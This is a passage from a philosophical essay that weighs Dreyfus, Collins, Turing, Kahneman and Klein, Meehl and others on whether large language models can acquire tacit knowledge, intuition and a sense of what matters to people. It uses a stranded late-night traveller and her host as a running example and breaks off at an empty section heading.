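Goldman used a case from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men share a ride to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his left late, five minutes ago. When asked who is more upset, 96% of people chose the man who had missed his plane by five minutes. Few of them could have stated a theory of regret that predicts this, but it is easy to imagine being him.

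If interpretive intuition works like this, a machine that never gets tired or regrets anything has no such experience to use in simulating ours. This is probably the best reason for thinking that a machine must resemble us to understand us. But simulation theory is about how people read each other, and it does not show that nothing else would work. Goldman himself accepted that people combine simulation with theorising. When people simulate others, they typically fail to set aside all their own knowledge and tastes, which Goldman treated as evidence that they do simulate. A host who never feels the cold, for example, may leave the guests shivering. To understand someone very unlike yourself, it might be better to draw on what many different people have reported about their lives, and an LLM has plenty of these reports to draw on.

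### Relevance without rules

Dreyfus saw one possible way for a computer to avoid the regress. Babies respond from birth to a few things that matter for survival, such as nipples and smiles, so a programmer might build in similar reflexes and let the machine learn the rest. In 1972 he knew of only one such project, a rudimentary program that modelled an infant learning to suck its thumb. He doubted the idea because nobody could explain how fixed responses turn into a flexible grasp of a situation.

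LLMs learn, though not in the way that babies do. Most are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is called attention. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, describe how it works. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much each of them should contribute, and then mixes their values in those proportions. For a whole text at once, the formula is:

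$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The product of Q and K gives a score for each pair of tokens, which is high when the query and key match well. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, stops the scores from getting too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

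Suppose someone gives an LLM the day's news and asks whether to back Smith. When the network processes "Smith" in the question, the earlier words "died", "yesterday" and "cloudy" might score 3, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives roughly 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total. "Died" gets about 84% of the weight, "yesterday" 11% and "cloudy" 4%. A real model repeats this many times, in parallel "heads" and successive layers, and a single weight is seldom as easy to interpret as in this invented example.

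Nobody has to write a rule that connects funerals with horse racing, because the model learns the numbers that turn tokens into queries and keys during training. Whatever it has learned about how grief affects performance is spread through its weights rather than stored as a labelled fact, and the words in the text activate that knowledge. The model therefore doesn't need a rule for choosing which rule to apply, so it avoids the regress. Attention can even do the kind of exhaustive checking that defeated Dennett's robots. A text of 10,000 tokens has up to 100 million pairs for each head in each layer, and modern chips process them very quickly by working on many at once.

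Attention also gets round a restriction that Dreyfus thought digital computers could not escape. He observed that people use the situation to understand the words and the words to understand the situation, but a computer has to fix the context before it can interpret the words. One of his examples was "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, had claimed that no imaginable program could work out that this "pen" is a playpen. Dreyfus added that the same words, whispered in a James Bond film, might well mean a fountain pen. A transformer doesn't have to fix the context first, because each layer revises its representation of a word in the light of other words, and the next layer works from the revised versions. Today's LLMs routinely handle ambiguities like these.

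Dreyfus held that a digital computer could not pick out what is relevant in open-ended situations because nothing matters to it, but LLMs now do a good deal of this without any needs of their own. His attack on hand-written rules has held up well, since AI made this progress after most of the field had given up trying to write common sense down.

A defender of Dreyfus can say that the model relies on our needs. People wrote the training text, and they wrote about deaths, missed trains and hungry guests because these things mattered to them. Ackermann and Emanuilov, critics of LLMs, say that the models exploit the "sediment of human worldhood encoded in language". I think this is the right way to save part of the argument, but it gives up the original conclusion. Needs may explain where our sense of what matters came from, even if the machine that uses it has none.

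The weaker claim still suggests that a sense of relevance learned from text should be least reliable about things people rarely write down, perhaps because they are too obvious or too bodily, as Weizenbaum thought, or because they concern only one person. Attention also works only on what is already in the model's input. Taylor's bettor happened to read the obituary column, but the attention formula would not make a machine open the newspaper. An assistant meant to notice such things needs access to the news and a standing instruction to check it.

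### Would caring make a difference?

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) replies on behalf of Dreyfus's philosophical tradition, which goes back to Martin Heidegger. He accepts that attention can pick out relevant features without a regress, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve. But he argues that the machine calculates relevance without caring about it. "Care" translates Heidegger's *Sorge*, which is roughly the way that beings who know they will die are invested in what they do. A model doesn't care in this sense because it has no death to face and nothing at stake.

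Shakeri also says that the lack of care is "genuinely explanatory" of some AI failures, so the dispute is about more than how to describe a machine that performs well. His examples are a medical system that saves money by denying treatment to expensive patients, a policing system that maximises arrests by concentrating on neighbourhoods that are already over-policed, and a recommendation system that promotes outrage because outrage gets clicks. Each system achieves its objective but cannot judge whether the objective is good, whereas a human manager in the same position might at least feel that something was wrong.

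These examples don't show that caring would have helped. The simpler explanation is that people gave the systems bad objectives, and Shakeri does not offer a lack of care as a rival explanation. He also acknowledges that corporations and bureaucracies, which are full of people who can care, often behave in the same way. His claim that a machine cannot question its objective could be tested by asking an LLM to design a hospital triage scheme that minimises cost, then checking whether its answer includes a warning that the scheme would abandon the sickest patients. If it did, a system without care would have done what Shakeri thinks requires care.

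Ackermann and Emanuilov make a bolder claim about performance, that LLMs make certain errors because they lack care, mood and a human sense of time. For instance, a model told that Aristotle learned from Galileo may explain how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy, although Galileo lived some nineteen centuries later. They concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to checks that developers have added to an unchanged architecture, and they expect similar mistakes to appear elsewhere. This makes their theory hard to refute, because they can attribute any success to the added checks. They also say that the architecture forces a model to continue. A model must indeed produce another token, but that token can be the start of "I don't know" or "Galileo came later".

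Caring surely affects how well people look after each other. A friend who is worried about the traveller will keep thinking about her after reading the message, check the trains, and wonder why she hasn't written again by midnight. But these are things the friend does, and developers could build an assistant that does them too. Good nurses notice what their patients need without sharing their pain. Caring can also get in the way. An anxious parent sees dangers that aren't there, and a bettor who is fond of Smith might dismiss what he read in the obituaries.

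I think caring is one way of directing attention to what matters and keeping it there, but nobody has shown that it is the only way. Shakeri's practical advice does not depend on whether it is. He wants a human to make any decision with irreversible consequences, because only someone who can suffer from a mistake has anything at stake. His reason mainly concerns responsibility, and it would apply even to a machine with excellent judgement.

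Suppose two assistants had the same information and always offered the traveller the same help at the same moments, but only one cared about her. She would get her car either way, but she might still prefer the assistant that cared, since people often want someone to be thinking of them as well as helping them. If she needs that, a machine that does not care cannot provide it, however well it anticipates her other needs.

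## The argument that tacit knowledge belongs to communities

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the main obstacle for machines is that much of the knowledge that lets people get on with each other belongs to communities, and individuals pick it up by living among others who already have it. Dreyfus thought a machine would need concerns of its own to see what matters, but in Collins's view a machine could have a body and any number of goals and still lack this knowledge. The argument goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

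### Going on in the same way

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

The examples the pupil has seen do not prove him wrong. They fit the teacher's formula, 2n, but they fit equally well a formula that gives 2n up to the 500th term and 4n − 1,000 after it. The teacher could explain that "add 2" means taking the same step each time, but the pupil might interpret "the same step" in an unexpected way too. Dreyfus's regress concerned finding the right rule among many, but this problem arises even with a single rule that everyone has agreed to follow, because no rule determines how it should be applied.

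Wittgenstein accepted that people follow rules, but he thought explanations end in training and shared practice. People brought up as we were write 1,002 without a further reason, and they correct anyone who doesn't.

The philosopher Peter Winch applied this to social life in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that following a rule requires the possibility of making a mistake. Someone whose only standard was what seemed right to him could never make one, so there has to be a standard that other people could learn and use to correct him. To understand what people are doing, an observer therefore has to know what they count as doing it properly. Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that Winch's book led him to Wittgenstein, and that he first heard of Polanyi and tacit knowledge when a referee told him that his first paper was about tacit knowledge.

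Collins illustrates the problem in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) with the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". How close is too close depends on the country, the hour, the crowd and whether the two people are the same sex. Someone could add all this to the rule, but the walker would still have to judge what kind of street he was in.

This is a good argument against trying to write down how to treat people as a list of instructions. It is less clear that a machine must belong to a community to learn this. Wittgenstein's pupil learns from examples and correction, and developers train LLMs in a loosely similar way. Winch's point does mean that the community still judges whether the machine has got things right. But much the same is true of a foreigner with excellent manners, who meets local standards she had no part in setting.

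### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

Collins's main contribution is to separate cases that Polanyi had treated together. He sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit because of how people happen to deal with each other. They may be keeping secrets, or they may not realise what someone else needs to hear. Collins watched the scientist Bob Harrison build a TEA laser, a kind of pulsed gas laser. Harrison knew that some leads had to be short, but the ones he considered short were still too long, and the laser didn't work. He eventually had to mount the heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench to bring their terminals close enough. Researchers later understood that the inductance of the leads mattered and settled on a limit of eight inches. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its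 Varieties* describes a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that his patient is annoyed. He could have paid more attention, or she could have told him. People can put any one piece of relational knowledge into words, but they could never do so for all of it at once.

Somatic tacit knowledge stays tacit because of the limits of our bodies and brains. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is useless to a rider, but Collins points out that this is only because bicycles fall over too fast. On a small asteroid with little gravity, a rider who began to tip could look up the formula in a booklet and adjust the handlebars in time. Machines don't share our limits, so Collins sees no obstacle in principle to automating these skills.

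Collins thinks that only collective tacit knowledge resists automation. Knowing how to balance on a bicycle is somatic, but riding one through traffic also requires knowledge of social conventions, such as how to catch a driver's eye at a junction so that he lets you pass and doesn't misread the look. These conventions differ between cities. On his first visit to China, Collins was in a car whose driver saved a few hundred metres by crossing an elevated highway and leaving it down the on-ramp, while the vehicles coming up parted to let him through. The Chinese passengers did not find this unusual. Collins suggested that drivers there shared responsibility for avoiding collisions, but he warned that nobody could drive by following this description.

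Collins thinks machines cannot acquire such knowledge because it keeps changing, and whoever has it must stay in touch with the people who are changing it. He illustrates this by adapting Ned Block's imaginary database of conversations. He sets aside its impossible size and supposes that someone has picked out all the sensible exchanges. The machine would still contain the language of only one moment, and one built in the 1940s would sound odd today. A person could keep it up to date, but then the social knowledge would be that person's. Collins uses the term "socialisation problem" for the unsolved problem of how anyone absorbs a society's ways.

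Collins argues that people cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he does not claim to have proved the problem insoluble or to be making a prophecy. The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that such knowledge is collective at all. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he objects that evidence about how people interact doesn't establish that collective facts also exist. If Turner is right, a machine might only need to learn from enough of those interactions.

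Collins also disagrees with Dreyfus about the importance of the body. He accepts that a society's language reflects the bodies most of its members have, so that a species without knees would probably have no word for "chair". But he thinks an individual can learn the language without the usual body. He cites Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and could not use her hands, yet was eloquent and well read. Collins himself spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without contributing to their experiments, and passed as one in an imitation game. If people can learn this much from talk alone, an LLM's lack of a body may matter less than which conversations it has learned from.

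### Will the host mind?

The traveller whose flight now lands at 11:40 pm is staying with a friend, and all three kinds of tacit knowledge affect what her assistant should do. Suppose the host keeps a spare key under a flowerpot and has never mentioned it because no guest has needed it. This knowledge is relational, and the host would share it if asked. When the traveller phones, she may hear exhaustion in the host's voice without being able to say how she recognises it. Henry suggests that Collins might class sensitivity to tone of voice as somatic, in which case a machine could learn to measure it.

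Whether the host will be offended depends on the customs of her community. "Don't worry, I'll wait up" is a sincere offer among some friends, but among others politeness requires it, and a considerate guest finds a hotel. A rule against arriving too late doesn't help much, because midnight may be fine on a Saturday in a town where people dine at ten but too late on a Tuesday in a house with school-age children. The assistant could also offend the host by trying to help. If it tells her not to wait up and to leave the key out, she may be relieved, or she may feel that her guest is treating her home as a hotel.

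### What Dreyfus and Collins wrote about driving

Dreyfus and Collins both used driving as an example of skill that goes beyond rules, so driverless taxis look like a test of their views. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reports that both believed computers would never drive, but their published claims were usually more qualified.

In *Mindless Machines* (1984), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe how people learn to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as staying 200 feet behind the next car at 25 miles an hour. An expert no longer uses the rules and responds to each situation based on its similarity to thousands of earlier ones. The brothers concluded that no program "using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts". *Communication Breakdown* (1986), a magazine extract from their work, makes its claim about "computers used as logic machines". Neither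 statement covers a machine that learns from examples. However, the 1984 article claims that most expertise depends on human qualities that no machine could ever mimic. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* reports that Dreyfus did not expect machine learning to produce expert behaviour either.

Collins wrote in 2010 that no machine could make the social judgements that go with everyday skills, and that it was impossible to imagine how to invent one that could. His most detailed example was traffic. A passage in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a 2010 blog post that seems to quote Collins, more bluntly describes the unspoken conventions of traffic as "unknowable to any entity but humans".

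Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Two years later, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan, in China, where the traffic had so surprised Collins. If knowing the conventions of traffic means being able to get passengers through it, the blunter claim is false. The Dreyfus brothers' narrower claim has held up much better, because developers relied heavily on networks trained on many recorded situations rather than just asking good drivers for their rules. Such a network is fairly close to the brothers' own description of an expert.

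Lowney asks whether Dreyfus and Collins were wrong and answers "Not really", because they had identified real and important skills. That seems generous, since Collins was arguing about what machines could do. A better defence of Collins is that people still do some of the socialising, as companies prepare their cars for each new city and remote staff advise a car that gets stuck. But a Londoner who moves to Wuhan also needs help at first, and accepting this defence means conceding that a machine can pick up local conventions if people help it.

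Traffic may be an unusually easy case, though. When a car misjudges a convention, other drivers brake or honk, and the car's sensors record their reactions. A host who minds a guest arriving at midnight may hide it by smiling and making tea, which gives a machine no sign of the mistake to learn from.

### Talk that never reaches the page

Collins returned to the subject in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). According to Lowney, the book sets conditions a machine would have to meet to match human tacit abilities, such as showing everyday common sense in a rigorous Turing test. Machines have since passed a Turing test, but in short conversations made up largely of small talk, which is probably not rigorous enough for Collins. Still, these machines are far more fluent than anything available in 2018, and they learned from text, without living in a community as its members do.

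In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) adapt the argument to LLMs. They accept that neural networks come much closer to being part of society than earlier AI did, and think this explains the networks' success. But they argue that LLMs still lack access to speech. New knowledge usually begins in conversation among small groups of experts who trust each other. Some of it is written down later, after the experts have settled many of the difficult judgements.

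Their main example comes from Collins's earlier fieldwork. He sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard type of detector could not work as claimed. One recipient called it "professionally done", but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and the physicists thought they had seen this sort of attack on relativity before. Collins and Thorne believe that physicists learn to make such judgements through years of conversation in their field, which LLMs do not take part in.

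This is convincing as an account of how physicists learn, but most of the reasons the physicists gave concern journals, careers and citations, which a program can look up. Collins and Thorne admit that an LLM might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but say physicists would be uneasy about relying on statistics, because a purely statistical filter would reject every radical new idea along with the crank ones. They may be right, but they did not show the paper to an LLM, so we can't know from this example whether its verdict would have been any worse.

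### The car and the goat

Collins and Thorne also argue that much of the apparent progress of LLMs is really progress in what people have written down. Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different box and reveals a goat. The contestant's first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, so the remaining box has a two-in-three chance and the contestant should switch.

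In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne presume that this was because people had discussed the example online or developers had corrected the answer. To test their explanation, they needed a puzzle that nobody had written about. In April 2025 they asked 20 LLMs what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse played the same game. All 20 advised switching to get the car. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and asked them the new question. Ten gave usable explanations, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Someone who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one, or ask for the open box, as one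 respondent proposed.

The comparison is slightly unfair because Collins and Thorne excluded four human replies, two of which gave no reasons. But even counting all 14 people, at least ten thought of the goat, while none of the models did. This result is worrying for anyone interested in anticipation, because the models misjudged what a person in a given situation would want.

It is much less clear that missing knowledge caused the mistake. Survival stories are full of people who run out of petrol and keep animals for milk, so the models had almost certainly learned that a goat might be worth more than a car. Collins and Thorne describe another kind of failure, called overshadowing, in which a model follows a famous example and ignores the details of the question. GPT-4o gave a cat in Schrödinger's box a 50% chance of being alive even though it had been told the cat was dead when it went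 in. They concede that overshadowing could also describe their apocalypse result. If so, the models had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, and eavesdropping on more conversations would not have helped.

Collins and Thorne predict that LLMs will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two because their paper will have put the answer into the written record. But a general improvement in reasoning would produce the same result, so only new, unpublished puzzles could distinguish between the two explanations. One of their own observations is also hard to explain this way. When Collins tried a version in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly, though it seems unlikely that anyone had discussed that online. Collins and Thorne call this success a puzzle.

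Recent mathematics is a bigger problem for Collins and Thorne, who write that LLMs fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that people have not discussed in writing. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that mathematicians learned in July 2026 of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Someone had found it with the AI model Fable, which could not have copied the answer because nobody had written it down. Collins and Thorne could reply that they expect machines to contribute in what they call hypernormal science, where experts agree so completely on methods and assumptions that research consists of solving set puzzles. That reply is fair, but it narrows their claim to saying that LLMs fail at new questions whose answers depend on social judgement. Chuma and colleagues give this narrower claim some support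 by arguing that a result no human has understood from the inside is easy to check but hard to teach, extend or value.

### How much do people write down?

The smaller claim is the one that matters for the traveller, and whether it is true depends on how much of a community's knowledge is written down. People write a great deal about manners, in etiquette guides, novels, advice columns and online arguments about house guests. They write most when somebody has broken a convention or a newcomer needs it explained. An LLM can learn a convention from thousands of cases in which someone took offence or didn't, even if none of these writers stated it correctly.

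However, if Collins is right, LLMs should do better with the customs of people who post a lot online than with those of communities that write little or whose languages make up a small part of the training text. Communities can differ in their needs as well as their manners. Henry notes, for example, that cultures differ in how troublesome a rash must be before someone sees a doctor. An assistant that applied the most common threshold in its training data to everyone would bother some people needlessly and leave others without help they wanted.

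The imitation game gives some evidence about one well-documented community. GPT-4.5 had learned the manner of young people immersed in internet culture well enough to pass as one, but only when Jones and Bergen told it to adopt that persona. Collins could fairly say that the researchers supplied the social judgement. But much as with the goat, the model seems to have had the knowledge and needed someone to point out that it applied.

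### Could an assistant become one of the household?

Public text won't reveal how this host feels about midnight arrivals. Her friends know because they have heard her talk about other guests. An assistant that had listened in her home for a year, with permission, might learn this too.

Collins and Thorne consider placing an LLM among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack the general training in physics that comes first, because people learn from a structured series of groups, while LLMs take in whatever text is available. They also consider it dangerous to feed speech into LLMs without limits, since science depends on controlling who takes part in the conversation. Neither worry applies strongly to a household, because it is a small group with a clear boundary and a model trained on ordinary language already has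 a fair amount of the general preparation. The more serious difficulty is that people may not want a machine listening, or may stop talking freely when it does.

Living among people isn't enough to make something a member of their community. Collins observes that cats and dogs live as closely with us as babies do but never learn to be embarrassed. An LLM has a better chance of becoming a member than a cat does because it can follow what people say. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, but an assistant can keep notes on what it hears and reread them later. If it writes and revises these notes itself, Collins's objection to the updated database mostly no longer applies, because no human has to do the updating.

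Whether this amounts to socialisation depends on how the assistant handles change. Suppose the host has always told her friends to turn up at any hour, and then she has a baby. Nobody announces a new rule about late arrivals, and her old invitation is still in the assistant's notes. A friend would realise that the invitation no longer covers midnight arrivals. An assistant that realised this too, and suggested a hotel before anyone complained, would be keeping up with the household in a way that Collins thought only people could.

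## The argument that intuition is learned pattern recognition

A friend who realises that an old invitation no longer covers midnight arrivals is not following a stated rule, but must have learned to judge such things somehow. On one view, intuition is the recognition of patterns learned from experience, and people cannot report the steps because they are not aware of any. If so, a machine with enough of the right experience could acquire intuition too. Having needs or growing up in a community would matter only as a way of getting that experience.

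### Educating a machine

Turing (1950) came to this idea partly by estimating how long it would take to program a machine by hand. In the paper that introduced the imitation game, he guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

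Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The teacher could use rewards to make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments to make it less likely. Turing noted that the machine need not feel anything for this to work. But rewards and punishments carry little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. The teacher therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, such as language. LLM training has rough equivalents of both. Pretraining provides a correction at almost every token, while the later training on ranked responses is closer to reward and punishment.

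Turing thought a machine could be taught without a normal body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, as the people who train LLMs are today.

In the same paper, Turing answered an objection that resembles Dreyfus's later argument. The objection was that people are not machines because nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if both come on together. Turing agreed that such rules were impossible to write, but denied that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws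 of nature that apply to their bodies. People could obey laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct. An LLM is an example of this, since it follows exact arithmetic at every step although nobody has given it a rule for late guests.

### Recognition without a stated rule

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who also studied chess players, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In this view, a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information provides the answer. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein accept this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). By their account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as when she notices that a friend looks tired.

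Chess provided some of the early evidence. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. Klein later studied commanders of firefighting crews, expecting them to choose between two options, but found that they usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. If they did, they changed the plan or moved on to the next one that came to mind.

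This account offers a way around Polanyi's difficulty, because a machine can learn from examples of experts' judgments without being given their rules. A radiologist who can't explain what a diseased lung looks like can still label ten thousand X-rays, and a network trained on those labels learns some of the radiologist's skill.

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) uses this difference to explain the history of AI. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. These programs worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach, because the interviews captured only the most rule-like part of what the specialists knew. LLMs hold the less rule-like knowledge in their weights. Cheng compares it to the skill of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text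 *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he uses, and each of these affects the others.

Cheng also tries to prove that no set of readable rules could capture what is valuable in an LLM, because such a set would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than LLMs. But the expert systems that failed contained only the rules that specialists could state, so their failure doesn't show that a better set, found another way, would fail too.

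### When to trust a hunch

Klein spent his career studying the successes of expert intuition, while Kahneman studied its errors. Despite their opposing views, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

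Confidence in an intuition is poor evidence that either condition has been met. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling did not fade. Feedback can also mislead, in settings that the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked". Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

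The first condition applies to machines as much as to people. If nothing observable today is related to tomorrow's outcome, more data won't help. Machines can meet the second condition more easily in some ways, because they can learn from far more cases than one person sees in a lifetime.

Both conditions held for a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care. They could often tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later used the cues to create a training programme for new nurses. A machine with sensors for what the nurses saw could learn from the same blood tests. An LLM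 trained only on the medical writing of the time would have missed the unpublished cues, and might have applied the adult signs to babies.

The environment is fairly regular for an assistant that reads calendars and messages. For example, people who land after the last train usually need a car. Feedback on offers comes quickly, because the traveller accepts or dismisses each one, but feedback is much worse when the assistant offers nothing. If she is stranded, it may never receive evidence of this unless a taxi receipt reaches her inbox, whereas a human secretary would probably hear about it the next morning. The setting can also become wicked. If the assistant offers a car after every late landing and she accepts out of convenience, it may infer that she dislikes the night bus, which she would have happily taken.

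Kahneman and Klein observe that anyone can recognise tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone, and years of calls provide the practice. It is harder to learn what a friend needs in the weeks after his father's death, because most people see few bereavements up close and the bereaved tend to thank everyone, whether or not they helped. Someone may feel sure that the friend wants company, visit every day, and never learn that he wanted to be alone. An LLM has learned from feedback that visitors seldom get, since many bereaved people have written frankly about which visits and remarks helped them and which hurt. This may help it avoid common mistakes, but it won't reveal what this particular man wants.

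### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists have compared human judgment with simple formulas for more than seventy years. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction.

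In 1954, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, reviewed about 20 such comparisons, which covered outcomes including academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface that later studies "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way", a passage Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

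Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was about 10% more accurate than clinicians' judgement. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formula had some of its largest advantages in predicting college grades, job turnover and suicide attempts, and in detecting throat infections.

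Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this advantage to consistency. People often judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the effect in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who used scores from a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a separate model to predict each clinician's judgments from the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they were fitted to predict.

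It may seem odd that a copy can beat the original, but simple algebra explains it. Suppose a judgment J is the sum of the model's prediction M and random noise, and the noise is unrelated to both the prediction and the true outcome Y. The correlations between them, written r, then satisfy:

$$r_{JY} = r_{MY} \times r_{JM}$$

If the model's predictions correlate 0.5 with the outcome and 0.8 with the clinician's judgments, the clinician's judgments correlate only 0.4 with the outcome. The model reproduces what the clinician has learned without the noise. Goldberg's result strongly supports the view that machines can learn intuition from examples, because the clinicians never had to explain their reasoning.

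These studies show that a trained person's feel for a case often adds less than the person thinks. The studies are much weaker evidence about whether machines can interpret people, because researchers had already chosen the question, the information to use and the outcome that would settle it. Kahneman and Klein say that building a good algorithm requires a suitable list of variables, a body of similar cases and an outcome that can be measured reliably. The traveller's message about her late flight comes with no list of possible answers, and her calendar doesn't record what she needed. People may also do some of the interpreting before the formula is used, since Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the data it can combine.

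LLMs remove some of these limits because they can take in ordinary language and propose answers that nobody listed in advance. But it is still hard to measure whether an answer met the person's need. Meehl's formulas also didn't involve reading people, so researchers have to test separately how well LLMs do it.

### What counts as tacit knowledge inside a network

A machine might reproduce an expert's verdicts by memorising cases, which would not be much of an intuition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that LLMs can do better than this and acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Davies was looking for something between a rule written into a program and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. He set three conditions, which Budding explains with a network that names the city where a landmark stands:

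- **Semantic description:** The inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- **Causal systematicity:** One internal mechanism must produce the answer for all inputs that depend on the same fact. A network that stored a separate answer for each sentence about the Eiffel Tower would fail.
- **Syntactic structure:** Those inputs must share some property inside the network that reliably engages the common mechanism.

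Davies himself thought that neural networks of this kind failed the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern of activity appears in both. Budding replies that the patterns don't need to be identical. LLMs represent words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that this similarity is enough for related inputs to go through the same processing.

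Closeness alone does not guarantee that, so the argument depends on experiments. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model also gave the new location when the prompts were reworded, while its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. We would expect this if a common mechanism produced the answers, because changing one memorised sentence should have left the others unchanged.

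Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to reworded prompts, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. Another team found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the original method may not have located the mechanism correctly. Meng and colleagues also worked with GPT-J, an early LLM.

Davies means something different by tacit knowledge than Polanyi and Collins do. An LLM can easily state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so Polanyi would not call that knowledge tacit. Davies's conditions also concern only the inside of one system, not a community. Even if Budding is right, meeting those conditions would support only the claim that an LLM can respond to "11:40 pm" and "twenty to midnight" through one mechanism rather than two memorised phrases. It would not show that the LLM has a good host's feel for guests.

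### What the tutors left out

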